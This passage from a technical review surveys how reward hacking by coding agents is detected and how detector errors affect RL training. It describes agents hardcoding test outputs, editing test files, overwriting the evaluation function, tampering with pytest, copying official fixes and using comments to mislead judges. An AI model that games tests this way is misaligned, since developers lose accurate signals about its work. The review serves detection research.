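Gabor and colleagues ran three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 unambiguous problems, Codex hardcoded one solution, Claude three and Gemini none. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hardcoded four, Claude three and Gemini two. Claude also submitted heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the unambiguous problems.

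The study used three detectors. One flagged programs that passed every visible test but failed a held-out test. Another flagged any change to the test files. The third was a panel of judge models. A human reviewed every submission that any detector flagged. Humans also checked programs that passed every test but that GPT-5 had labeled heuristic, for a total of 27 reviews.

The researchers compared seven judge models with the human verdicts on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude:

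| Judge | False positives, unambiguous | Missed, unambiguous | False positives, ambiguous | Missed, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Gabor and colleagues give the number of true cases as 12, but their counts for the two agents add up to 11, and the number of submissions each judge reported is also consistent with 11. Seven of the 11 were on ambiguous problems, so the three judges with perfect recall on unambiguous problems had only four cases to find. A judge that catches only 47% of such cases would find all four about one time in 20.

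GPT-5 reported 12 submissions and was wrong about three, for a precision of 75%. Two of the false positives came from tests that required an exact number of decimal places, which varied between outputs. In the published example, Claude's program computes the answer and then compares it with known values. If the result is very close to 33.4, for instance, it prints exactly "33.4". The human reviewers accepted this because the stored values affect only the formatting. A literal check would also flag this program, since it contains many expected outputs.

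The paper describes the third false positive inconsistently. In one place, it is a legitimate program that GPT-5 called heuristic because it contained an adjustable parameter. In another, it is a heuristic solution that GPT-5 called reward hacking.

Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem whose test was faulty. The answer had to consist of positive integers, but the test expected "3 0" for the input 27. Codex added special logic to produce this wrong answer, and the reviewers counted that as hacking because the agent fitted its solution to the test instead of the problem. Without access to the test, a judge can't tell where the special logic came from, and it may look like an ordinary bug.

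### Comparing the judge with held-out tests

Across all three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. Human review classified them as follows:

| Cause | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 |
| Legitimate but too slow | 3 |
| Legitimate but missing an edge case | 1 |

Only half of the submissions this detector flagged were hacks. Each of the four legitimate programs failed just one held-out test. But a developer can't ignore single failures, because agents often combine hardcoding with a real algorithm that passes many held-out tests.

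The detector also found only 7 of the 14 hacks the three agents produced. Three of the missed hacks failed even the visible tests, so they would get no reward under a binary scheme. The other four passed every test. Three of those were on ambiguous problems, and in the fourth Gemini edited the test script but also wrote a correct solution.

Heuristic solutions can also pass held-out tests. Claude wrote three that did, helped by poorly chosen tests for one of the problems. One of its heuristic programs in the study uses brute force for small inputs and returns 0 for all large ones. A judge that reads the code can find this shortcut even if 0 happens to be the right answer for every large input tested.

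Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little to the judges, and they used only GPT-5 and the file check in later runs with other models. However, they only spot-checked the submissions that no detector had flagged and assumed the rest were legitimate. A hack that got past every detector would not appear in the table, so the number of missed cases is a lower bound, and the method can't reveal a blind spot that all the judges share.

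### When the final code is not enough

Gomez used EvilGenie's nine ambiguous problems to test whether agents would cheat less if they could report a broken test. Some runs included a reporting tool, some a written policy against reward hacking, and some both. A GPT-4o judge looked for hardcoding, using almost the same prompt as EvilGenie and seeing only the problem and the final code. A separate check compared digital fingerprints of the test files before and after each run. These were the results for eight models, with 360 runs in each condition:

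| Condition | Hardcoded only | Edited a test file | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 50 | 35 | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 22 | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 12 | 23 | 9.7% |
| Tool and policy | 4 | 15 | 5.3% |

Across all four conditions, the judge flagged 100 runs and the file check flagged 95, but they had only two runs in common. The judge labeled the other 93 runs with edited test files as legitimate or heuristic.

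The final program doesn't show that the agent changed a test file, so these 93 runs aren't evidence that GPT-4o reads code badly. The program was correct in 70 of the 95 runs with an edit, and often the agent had edited a faulty test. The edited test let a wrong program pass in only ten runs. Gomez counts every edit as reward hacking, whatever the quality of the solution. The file check, in turn, can't detect hardcoding, and it found nothing in 98 runs that the judge flagged for it.

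The judge's flags don't reliably identify wrong answers either. In 14 runs that Gomez examined, the output was correct, but the scoring counted the task as unsolved because the judge had flagged the run. Some of these runs came from a further condition with only a brief instruction not to cheat.

Gomez acknowledges that GPT-4o was less capable than the models it judged. The audit of edited files doesn't measure how much hardcoding the judge missed, so the drop from 50 hardcoded runs to 4 could partly reflect hardcoding that became harder to recognize. A stronger judge or a human review of unflagged programs would help rule this out.

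### Judging a record of the work

TRACE, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tests judges on complete records of coding sessions. It contains 517 records, averaging about 26 messages each, and 249 of them are benign. The hacks fall into 54 categories, including hardcoding, edited tests and tool misuse. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records on instruction, and three software engineers reviewed them for realism and labeled the hacks. About 81% passed this review.

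The prompt specified subtle hacks and benign sessions that are hard to recognize as benign. This makes TRACE a demanding test, but a judge may detect a different share of hacks in real training.

The researchers first showed each judge one record at a time. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45%. When judges could compare several records, its score rose to 63%. Although the paper sometimes describes the 63% as the share of hacks found, the detection rate is really a macro F1 score. For either class, hacked or benign, F1 combines precision P and recall R:

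F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The macro score is the average of the two F1 values. Random guessing would score about 50% on a collection split as evenly as TRACE, so 45% is poor. However, a judge whose flags are all correct can still score this low if it misses most of the hacks. If it found only 10% of them, it would score about 43%. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved like this, with perfect precision and very low recall.

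Opus also gained the most from comparison, improving by 34 percentage points with groups of ten records. Judges did better when more of the records in a group were benign, probably because they could see more clearly what normal work looks like. The groups resemble those in GRPO. If nearly all the programs in a GRPO group were hardcoded, a judge would have few genuine solutions to compare them with.

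Judge models were much better at categorizing syntactic hacks than semantic hacks, which depend more on intent and context. Their scores for identifying the right category were mostly between 0.6 and 0.95 for syntactic hacks, such as changing tests or targeting particular test cases, and ranged from 0 to 0.4 for semantic hacks, such as leaking information or misusing tools. Humans did well on both, though this may be partly because human reviewers also labeled the benchmark.

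The paper gives no false-positive rate for individual judges. It reports that 3.5% of benign records in its analysis were flagged unanimously, so each judge involved flagged at least that share. The three best judges agreed 90.9% of the time, far more often than we would expect from their detection scores. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

To see why judges failed, the researchers read 34 randomly chosen records for each model. Judges often treated a hack as acceptable because the user in the record had accepted the result. They also tended to excuse an agent that admitted a flaw, such as inefficient code. Successful judges usually quoted specific code and worked out its consequences, for example that a test would always pass because it compared two identical values.

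### Contest problems and software projects

Judges struggle more with large software projects than with contest problems. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this on tasks with deliberately wrong tests. It changed an expected output or added an assertion that contradicted an existing one, and told agents to follow the task description if it conflicted with the tests. A program that follows the description should fail these tests, so a pass is a sign of cheating. This gives much more reliable labels than EvilGenie's and doesn't require a human to review every program.

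The researchers collected 193 passing records on altered LiveCodeBench problems and 2,371 on altered tasks from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software projects. Both judges used the same prompt:

| Judge | Cheating detected, contest problems | Cheating detected, software projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86–89% (both judges) | 42–50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86–89% (both judges) | 57–65% |

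These rates cover every way of cheating, so they don't measure how well the judges recognize hardcoding. On one version of the software tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of changing test cases. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, and on another version they mostly special-cased the tests.

One case the judge missed was a Django task to replace the outdated option name `db` with `database`. The altered test required `db` to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4, as the judge, accepted the explanation because the code supported both names. It did not flag that giving priority to the old name contradicts the purpose of the task.

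A judge that saw only the final code would not have seen the agent's reasoning, and it might also have had trouble recognizing why the order of two option names mattered. The software tasks also have more files, longer records and different kinds of cheating than the contest problems, so the drop in detection can't be attributed to code size alone.

Zhong and colleagues also ran the judges on tasks with the original tests. They inspected some of the flagged records and found that most contained cheating, so the share flagged is an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

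### Newer judges and hardcoded sizes

Stronger judges can still disagree with humans about which stored values are legitimate. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to review 453 programs written to run fast on graphics processors. All had passed hidden tests and run faster than a reference implementation. GPT-5.5 flagged 40 programs and Claude flagged 14, but only six programs were flagged by both.

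On review, the researchers judged two of those six to be legitimate. Their loops had fixed limits of 64 and 128 iterations, which matched the sizes specified in the benchmark. Fixing such limits in advance is a standard way to make these programs faster. Both judges objected because the programs would fail at larger sizes, which the task did not require them to handle.

The researchers counted the other four as genuine hacks, but one is less clear than the judges' explanations suggest. The task was to compute a running product of the numbers in each row. The program stopped multiplying once the product reached zero and left the remaining results at zero. Claude objected that inputs whose product never reached zero would give wrong results, but the loop never stops early on those inputs. GPT-5.5 gave the better reason that an infinite or undefined value later in the row could change the result.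 A reviewer who read only the two verdicts would have missed this difference.

Requiring both judges to agree would reduce the flags from 48 to six but miss some real problems. The eight programs that only Claude flagged used incorrect simplifications that happened to give nearly the right outputs on the hidden tests. The 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged mostly differed from the reference in edge cases, which the researchers considered arguable errors rather than deliberate exploitation.

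### The case for using a judge

A judge can recognize shortcuts that have no fixed form. The straight-line formula `n*7//30+2` passes the literal and branch checks, but a reader who knows what a prime is can see that it doesn't count primes. A judge can also, in principle, clear a legitimate table or edge case by checking it against the task. EvilGenie suggests that this works well on short, self-contained problems.

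This ability makes a judge more expensive and easier to mislead. In the training run by Li and colleagues, a judge would have had to review 786,432 programs, which would cost about $7,900 at an assumed price of one cent per review. A record of a long software task is much longer than a contest solution, so reviewing it costs more, and evidence from ImpossibleBench suggests the verdict would also be less reliable.

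Code comments can mislead a judge that never sees the agent's reasoning. A comment such as "required for backward compatibility" might make a suspicious branch look legitimate. A developer could remove comments before the review, though this would also remove honest explanations. Gabor and colleagues point out that held-out tests are less vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, because comments don't change a program's output.

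Cheaper checks can reduce the number of reviews. Kim and colleagues use rules to select suspicious records, then tell their judge that most are false positives and that its job is to discard those. Gabor and colleagues suggest running held-out tests first and sending fewer programs to the judge. That would save money, but a judge that reviewed only programs that failed a held-out test would never receive the three heuristic solutions from Claude that passed them all.

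## How often legitimate code is flagged

Of the four signals, only review by a judge model has a published false-positive rate on programs that include hardcoded solutions. Nobody seems to have published a rate for literal matches or input-keyed branches on their own. Rates for length have been measured only for bug fixes that pass their tests without repairing the bug. Jiang and colleagues combined length, literals and branches in one classifier, but its AUC measures how well it ranks programs, not how many legitimate ones it would flag at a given cutoff.

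The table below lists the available rates, including some for cheating in general. Two of the detectors have not been discussed yet. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) trained a small classifier on records of agents working in a command-line terminal. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) counts a program as cheating only if it meets three conditions. An empty cell means there is no measurement to report.

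| Signal | Data | What counted as a hit | False-positive rate or precision | Recall | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (size of a patch) | 542 bug fixes, half of them overfitted (Yang and colleagues) | Passes the tests without repairing the bug | 55.7% false positives | 44.3% | Dataset labels |
| Literals alone | | | | | |
| Input-keyed branches alone | | | | | |
| Judge (GPT-5) | 308 contest programs (Gabor and colleagues) | Reward hacking, mostly hardcoding | 1% false positives, 75% precision | 83.3% | Humans, for flagged programs |
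| Judge (Claude Opus 4) | Software tasks with impossible tests (Zhong and colleagues) | Any cheating | | 57–65% | Labels follow from the altered tests |
| Several judges | Benign coding records in TRACE | Any of 54 kinds of hack | At least 3.5% false positives | | Three software engineers |
| Two judges in agreement | 453 graphics programs (*KernelBench-Verified*) | Genuine exploit | 67% precision (4 of 6) | | The researchers |
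| Broad rules, before a judge | 2,499 coding records (Kim and colleagues) | Any cheating | 5.7% precision, about 21% false positives | | Judge models |
| Small trained classifier | 690 terminal records (Belenky and colleagues) | Any cheating | 5% false positives, by choice of cutoff | 83.0% | Benchmark labels |
| Code match plus two graders | 400 flagged programs (Hu and colleagues) | Two kinds of tampering | 100% precision | | Manual inspection |
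| Held-out tests, for comparison | 462 contest programs (Gabor and colleagues) | Reward hacking | 50% precision | At most 50% | Humans, for flagged programs |

### How firm the 1% is

GPT-5's result on EvilGenie is the closest thing to a false-positive rate for hardcoding, but it rests on very few cases. GPT-5 had three false positives among 296 programs (1%) and found ten of 12 hacks (83.3%). (If there were 11 hacks, as the counts for the two agents imply, recall was 81.8%.) The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 0.2% to 3% for the false-positive rate and about 52% to 98% for recall. Both intervals assume that the unflagged programs were clean, which humans only spot-checked.

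The false positive rate also depends on which programs are counted. Many of the legitimate programs failed the visible tests, so under a binary reward a flag could not lower their reward. Only about 180 of the legitimate programs from the two agents passed. If all three false positives were among those, the rate for programs that would earn a reward is closer to 1.7%.

Held-out tests flag legitimate code at about the same rate. On the unambiguous problems, the three agents wrote 262 legitimate programs that passed the visible tests, and four of those programs (1.5%) failed a held-out test.

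### A classifier set to 5%

Belenky and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate that they set to 5%. Their classifier gives every record a score, and they pick the cutoff that 5% of the clean test records exceed. 83.0% of the cheating records exceed that cutoff. With 223 cheating records and 467 clean ones in the test set, that means about 185 correct flags and 23 wrong ones.

The classifier uses a network of about 14 million parameters to turn each record into 128 numbers, from which a simple statistical model estimates the probability of cheating. It takes far less compute to run than a large judge model. On a subset of 442 records, the classifier detected 90.6% of the cheating, while GPT-5.4 acting as a judge detected 71.3% at the same false-positive rate.

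These records cover hardcoding only in part. They come from Terminal-Wrench, a dataset in which researchers asked agents to cheat on command-line tasks. Its categories include reading a checker's source code to extract the expected outputs, which is a typical first step in hardcoding, but also hollow implementations, faked outputs and loopholes in the instructions. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for hardcoded answers.

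The classifier also relies on what the agent wrote while it worked. When the researchers removed that text and left only the commands and their output, recall fell to 8.5%. A second classifier, trained from scratch without the text, reached 22.8%. We therefore shouldn't expect anything near 83% from a detector given only a finished program.

Letting a judge read the agent's reasoning creates additional false positives. Terminal-Wrench includes agents that were told to cheat but didn't produce a rewarded exploit. The judge, GPT-5.4, gave these records a median suspicion score of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for agents not told to cheat. Belenky and colleagues excluded the first group when they calculated the judge's error rate, arguing that the judge was right to react to the talk of cheating. But in the cleaned dataset, 1,164 of the 2,376 records in this group are legitimate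 solutions. In training, a judge that reacts the same way could flag an agent for considering a lookup table, even if the agent decided against using it.

### FrogNano's two-stage filter

The first stage of the filter that Kim and colleagues built for FrogNano uses rules to search the agent's commands, code changes, test edits and claims of success. One rule selects records in which the agent looks through the project's history, because the history may contain the official fix. Programmers also often do this to find out when a bug appeared. Another rule selects any submission that changes a file the graders' tests also change, which usually means the agent added a test for its own fix.

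The rules selected 546 of 2,499 records, and the judging stage confirmed 31 of them as cheating, a precision of 5.7%. If every unselected record was clean, the rules selected 515 of 2,468 legitimate records, a false-positive rate of about 21%. These counts do not give the rules' recall. If 1% of the 1,953 unselected records contained cheating, the rules would have missed about 20 cases and found 31.

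The judge gets the reference fix, the names of the hidden test files and a list of innocent patterns. One pattern on the list is a set of identical edits to configuration files, found in about 200 of 220 submissions for the documentation tool Sphinx. The agents didn't make these edits, which were already in the container where they worked, but a rule against changing test settings could still flag over 90% of the Sphinx submissions.

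In a subtler case from the mathematics library SymPy, an agent changed an existing test for the minimum of no numbers to expect negative infinity instead of an error. The new expectation is correct because the reference fix also removes the error, but the edit looks like weakening a test.

Three judge models voted on each case, with 93.02% overall agreement. But Kim and colleagues say that about five of the confirmed test-weakening cases are borderline, because the new expected value was as strict as the old one and matched what the agent's code did. In these cases, the agent may have misunderstood the bug.

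The rules cover much more than hardcoding, including copying the official fix from the internet, skipping tests and hiding errors. Weakened tests dominate the confirmed cases. The category closest to hardcoding is the narrow special-case fix, such as the determinant branch at five rows, but the discussion of the results gives no separate count for it. So neither the 5.7% nor the 21% is an error rate for input-keyed branches.

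The confirmed cases make up 1.2% of the 2,499 records, but the paper also reports an attempt rate of 3.07% and, in its main text, a figure of 2.5%. The percentages may come from a different set of runs, because 3.07% matches 46 of 1,500, and three runs on the benchmark's 500 tasks would produce 1,500 records. The paper doesn't state the denominator, so the discrepancy remains unresolved. It affects the rules' precision much more than their false-positive rate. If the rules selected 21.3% of records, as the main text reports, and 3.07% of records were cheating, precision would be about 14% and the false-positive rate about 19%.

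The paper also says that the grading system blocked every attempt. Yet it calls its worked example, a Django task, a confirmed, effective hack. The agent downloaded the official fix from GitHub, submitted code that differs from it only in the wording of a comment, and received full reward. The graders restore the original test files to counter weakened tests, but this doesn't stop an agent from copying the fix. In the judge's instructions, "effective" means only that the behavior could plausibly have changed the reward, and the agent might have found the same fix alone. But the paper uses the same word when it reports an effective rate of 0%, so this contradiction is also unresolved.

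*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) uses a similar filter to look for copied source code. Its judge must answer "no" unless it can cite a specific file, command or quotation that shows copying. This rule should keep legitimate programs from being flagged, but it should also miss some cheating that leaves no clear trace.

### What the base rate does to precision

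If b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Base rates of cheating vary widely among current models. The security startup Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. These figures include all kinds of cheating, so hardcoding alone must be rarer in these scenarios. It could be much more common in a training run that rewards it.

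The next table combines each of these base rates with GPT-5's 83.3% recall and three false-positive rates: GPT-5's 1%, the 5% that Belenky and colleagues chose, and the 21% of FrogNano's rules.

| Base rate | Precision at 1% | Precision at 5% | Precision at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 40% | 12% | 3% |
| 4.1% | 78% | 42% | 15% |
| 50.9% | 99% | 95% | 80% |

At the lowest base rate, most of the judge's flags are wrong even though it clears 99% of honest runs.

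EvilGenie's results don't show whether most of GPT-5's flags would be right or wrong on a model that rarely cheats. The 1% false-positive rate comes from three errors in 296 programs, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.2% or 3%. At a base rate of 0.8%, precision would be about 77% with the lower rate and about 18% with the higher one.

A developer should also work out the base rate of hardcoding among the programs that pass, since failing programs get nothing under a binary reward. On hard problems, this rate can differ greatly from the rate among all programs. In the earlier group of 15 failed attempts and one lookup table, only one program in 16 is hardcoded, but it is the only one that passes, so any flag on a passing program would be correct.

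### Requiring more than one sign

Requiring a program to fail two checks before it counts as hardcoded can improve precision. If the checks make mistakes independently, their combined false-positive rate is the product of their individual rates, f₁f₂. Their combined recall is likewise r₁r₂, so together they miss more hardcoded programs than either check alone.

FrogNano's counts show how selecting records with rules first could reduce the number of honest ones a judge flags. Suppose a judge with GPT-5's error rates on EvilGenie reviewed all 2,499 records, 31 of which involve cheating. It would flag about 26 of the cheating records and about 25 honest ones, for a precision of 51%. If it reviewed only the 546 records that the rules selected, it would still flag about 26 cheating records but only about five honest ones. Precision would rise to around 83%, with 78% fewer reviews.

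The rules' mistakes and the judge's mistakes probably aren't independent. The rules select honest records that look like cheating, and the judge is most likely to flag those wrongly. In the worst case, all 25 honest records that the judge would wrongly flag are among the 515 that the rules select, and the first stage saves money without improving precision.

Hu and colleagues combine checks that are more different from each other. They study three ways of tampering with the Python test tool pytest. A program can end the test process early with a signal of success, return an object that claims to equal anything, or add a settings file that reports failures as passes. They count a program as a confirmed hack if

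- a scan of the code finds one of the three methods,
- the program passes the ordinary, exploitable grader, and
- it fails a strict grader, which runs the function outside pytest and compares the outputs as text.

Each condition covers a weakness in the others. The scan might find code that never runs, or that makes no difference because the solution is correct anyway, and a program might fail the strict grader for an unrelated reason. The researchers inspected 200 flagged programs of the first type and 200 of the third, and all 400 were hacks, so the true precision for such programs is very probably above 99%. They did not measure recall.

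This criterion can't find hardcoded answers because the strict grader uses the same test inputs as the ordinary one. The prime table `return{10:4,100:25}[n]` would pass both. In one of the study's experiments, two of the four models kept passing the strict grader during training, which Hu and colleagues attribute mainly to hardcoded test cases.

The idea should still work if held-out tests replace the strict grader. A program would then count as hardcoded if its literals match the expected outputs, it passes the visible tests and it fails a held-out one. With f(7)=4 held out, this rule flags the prime table, which crashes on 7. It doesn't flag the buggy counter that leaves out n, because that program contains neither 4 nor 25. It misses the straight-line formula `n*7//30+2` for the same reason.

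In the earlier example with small whole-number answers, 41% of legitimate programs matched an expected output by coincidence. On EvilGenie, 1.5% of legitimate programs that passed the visible tests failed a held-out one. If the two were independent, a check that requires both would flag roughly 0.6% of legitimate programs. No one has measured this rate, and it could be higher if complicated problems lead to both more literals and more bugs.

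Hu and colleagues used several models as judges to accept or reject programs before delivery, and even the models that let through almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Most of them accepted more hacks when they were shown that the program had passed the ordinary grader. A developer who wants a judge as a separate check should probably not give it the test result.

### When the confirming test is wrong

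A new test can confirm a suspicion, as in TestJack, but only if the test itself is right. Rajan measured how often tests written by a language model are wrong. He was trying to repair 11 software tasks, from Django and the astronomy library Astropy, that had scored poorly in a quality audit. For each task, a model wrote new tests to block wrong patches that the old tests accepted. A judge model then read each new test and decided whether it would catch the wrong patch.

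According to the judge, this repaired 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan then ran eight of the tests the judge had endorsed. One worked as intended, six failed on the reference solution, and one could not run properly because of how the test file was set up. The judge correctly identified what each of the six invalid tests was supposed to check, but missed that the test couldn't run or had the requirement backwards. One expected Django's `escape()` function to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, when the function does the opposite. Another supplied the same argument twice, which crashes in Python regardless of the patch.

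Rajan then added a step that runs every new test on the reference solution before the judge sees it. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, the reference solution failed 65 (61.9%). Nearly every correct program would fail these invalid tests, so they could make a mild suspicion about an honest solution look confirmed. Using several tests makes this worse if failing any one of them counts against the program. If 61.9% of tests are invalid and the errors are independent, three tests have only about a 6% chance of all being valid. In practice the errors cluster. For one Astropy task, the reference solution passed none of the tests the model wrote in three rounds.

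Discarding the invalid tests and asking for new ones solved much of the problem. Nine of the 11 tasks counted as repaired, whereas only three would have if the invalid tests had been discarded but not replaced. Simply asking for more tests worked as well as asking the model to check different properties.

A test that the reference solution passes can still be unfair, because it may require a particular error message or order of results that the task never mentions. Running each new test on a second correct solution, written independently, would expose some of these unstated requirements, but for many training problems developers have only one reference solution, or none.

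## What happens when a flag changes the training reward

When a program is flagged during training, a developer can lower its reward, drop it from the update, or only report it. If the flag is wrong, reporting it wastes some of a reviewer's time. Lowering the reward or dropping the program also changes which programs training reinforces.

### One false positive in a group of four

Take the earlier version of the prime-counting task in which n never exceeds 100, and suppose the model writes four programs. One tests each number by division and passes. Another legitimately stores the 25 primes and also passes. The other two fail. A detector then wrongly flags the program with the stored primes. If a pass earns 1, GRPO gives these advantages:

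| Program | Report only | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division, passes | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Stored primes, passes but flagged | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.41 | no update |
| Each failed attempt | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.71 |

A penalty of 1 cancels the reward for the stored primes, so training treats this correct program like the two failures. With a penalty of 2, it ranks below them. If the developer drops it, the model learns nothing from it, but the division program becomes the only success in a group of three and gets a larger push. (Dropping the flagged program after calculating the advantages would avoid this, and the other three would keep +1, −1 and −1.)

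The larger push does no harm if the remaining success is a general solution. But if it is the lookup table `return{10:4,100:25}[n]` and the detector misses it, the hardcoded program gets the same larger push. A false positive on a legitimate program has then strengthened the training signal for a hardcoded one.

False positives do more harm on hard problems. If only one of 16 programs solves the task and the detector wrongly flags it, dropping it or subtracting 1 from its reward leaves all the remaining rewards equal, and the model learns nothing from the group. Subtracting 2 gives the correct program an advantage of about −3.9 and each failure about +0.26, so training discourages the only program that worked.

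### Penalties and screening in practice

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared penalties with dropping, which they call screening. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems for 200 steps and ran each setup with three random seeds. The penalty was the same size as the reward for a correct solution.

The loophole in this benchmark let a model replace the function that evaluated its solution. The prompt mentioned that this function was called `run_tests()`, and if the model defined its own function with that name, the new one replaced the real one. A program counted as a hack if it passed its own version but failed the real tests. Unlike a hardcoded solution, such a program need not contain any expected output, so a literal check may find nothing. The same trick also works on every problem, whereas a lookup table needs new answers each time. The hacking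 rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would hardcode under the same interventions.

Without intervention, models learned the hack in every run, and the trained models used it about 79% of the time in evaluation. The researchers tried four kinds of detector: exact labels, the same labels with random errors added, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge.

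| Detector | Hacking with penalty | Hacking with screening | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | About 0% | 0.9% | Above that of a model trained without the loophole |
| Labels with 10% or 30% errors | 15% on average at 10% errors, with one run of three hacking | More than with the penalty | Lower, especially with the penalty |
| Probe | 0% | One run of three hacked | Better than with the judge |
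| Judge model | No run above 20% | Two runs of three hacked | Well below the results with exact labels or the probe |

Across all the detectors, with equal numbers of screening and penalty runs, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. But screening preserved 2.3 percentage points more task accuracy when the detectors were equally accurate. This fits the group of four above. Screening gives the model no reason to avoid a hack, while a penalty pushes it away from everything the detector flags, including legitimate programs.

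Screening can also increase the influence of hacks that the detector misses. If screening removes half the programs from a batch, each remaining program has more weight in the update, and on hard problems few programs that aren't hacks earn a reward. *Steering RL Training* attributes one of the failed screening runs to this effect.

The judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50%. Many of its flags must have been false positives, which probably explains much of the lost task accuracy.

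Three runs per setup is a small sample, and a larger study by the same researchers had less encouraging results. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used the same loophole but ran each setup ten times, for 400 steps. With a plain penalty from a probe or a judge, the model still learned the hack in most runs. A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training.

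The detectors in the first study also had an advantage, because the probe was trained on examples of the same loophole and the judge's prompt described overwriting the evaluation function. In the second study, the standard probe was trained on other kinds of data, and the judge's prompt didn't mention the loophole. The second setup is closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't know in advance how a model will cheat.

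### When cheating still pays

Wong and colleagues calculate that, with a detector that is right 90% of the time and a model that solves 35% of problems, a real attempt earns more than a hack on average (about 1.25 compared with 0.8). On harder problems, cheating may still earn more, even with a fairly accurate detector.

Their example can be turned into a general rule. Let C be the reward for passing, P the penalty for a flag, and p the chance that a real attempt passes. Let r be the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. A program that cheats and always passes earns C − rP on average. A real attempt earns pC − fP, assuming that the detector is equally likely to flag correct and failed attempts. The real attempt earns more when

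(r − f)P > (1 − p)C

In the benchmark, C and P are both 3, and valid code earns another 0.5 either way, which gives the 0.8 and 1.25 above. The rule also applies to hardcoding, since code that looks up the visible tests in a table always passes them.

When the penalty equals the reward, an honest attempt earns more than a hardcoded answer only if p > (1 − r) + f, meaning the model's success rate on a problem exceeds the detector's miss rate plus its false-positive rate. That sum is about 18% for GPT-5's results on EvilGenie. For the rule that flags any literal match, it is 41% in the earlier example with small whole-number answers, even if the rule catches every table.

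If the penalty is only half the reward, p has to exceed 50% even with a perfect detector. Wong and colleagues found that light penalties did not reduce hacking at all. Heavier penalties did reduce it, but when the penalty rose with the detector's score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward, 40% of runs degenerated, with models learning to return only incorrect answers.

Raising the success rate also makes hacking less likely. In the second study, every run without a detector learned to hack on the hardest set of problems, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set.

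### Two systems that act on flags

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained to write and improve machine-learning programs. These programs can take minutes or hours to run. If a judge model flags a program, the training system reportedly skips the run and assigns a reward of −0.5. Skipping the run saves computing time, but a wrongly flagged program never gets a score that might reveal the mistake. The paper's summary of its results includes no error rate for the judge.

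Flags can also steer a search that doesn't train a model. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a coding agent improves a pool of programs. A second agent reads each new program after it is scored. If this agent decides that the program exploits the scoring function, Vesper bars it from becoming a parent of later programs. This is similar to dropping a sample from training.

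One test of Vesper was packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best valid packings score about 2.636. Without the check, the highest recorded score was over 10 billion, so some programs had clearly exploited the scorer. In one setup with GPT-5.2-Codex as the coding agent, the checker flagged 29 of 352 programs (8.2%).

This model's best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without the check, after Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3, so their scores don't support their claim that the check improved its results. With the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, the checker flagged nothing, and the best score was lower with the check (2.627) than without it (2.636). The researchers attribute the difference to the tokens the check used, but with only two runs per setup, it could be chance.

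Ishibashi and colleagues report no false-positive rate. The checker flagged none of the cheaper model's roughly 370 programs, so it produced no false positives there. But the paper doesn't show how many of the flags on the stronger model's programs were correct.

### How much wrongly rewarded code is hardcoded

Penalizing hardcoded programs removes only part of the undeserved reward if genuine but incorrect attempts also pass the tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined which kinds of wrong programs a training run rewards.

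Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Five runs used the original tests, which average about three per task, and five used a separate set that averages about 105. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything except the tests stayed the same.

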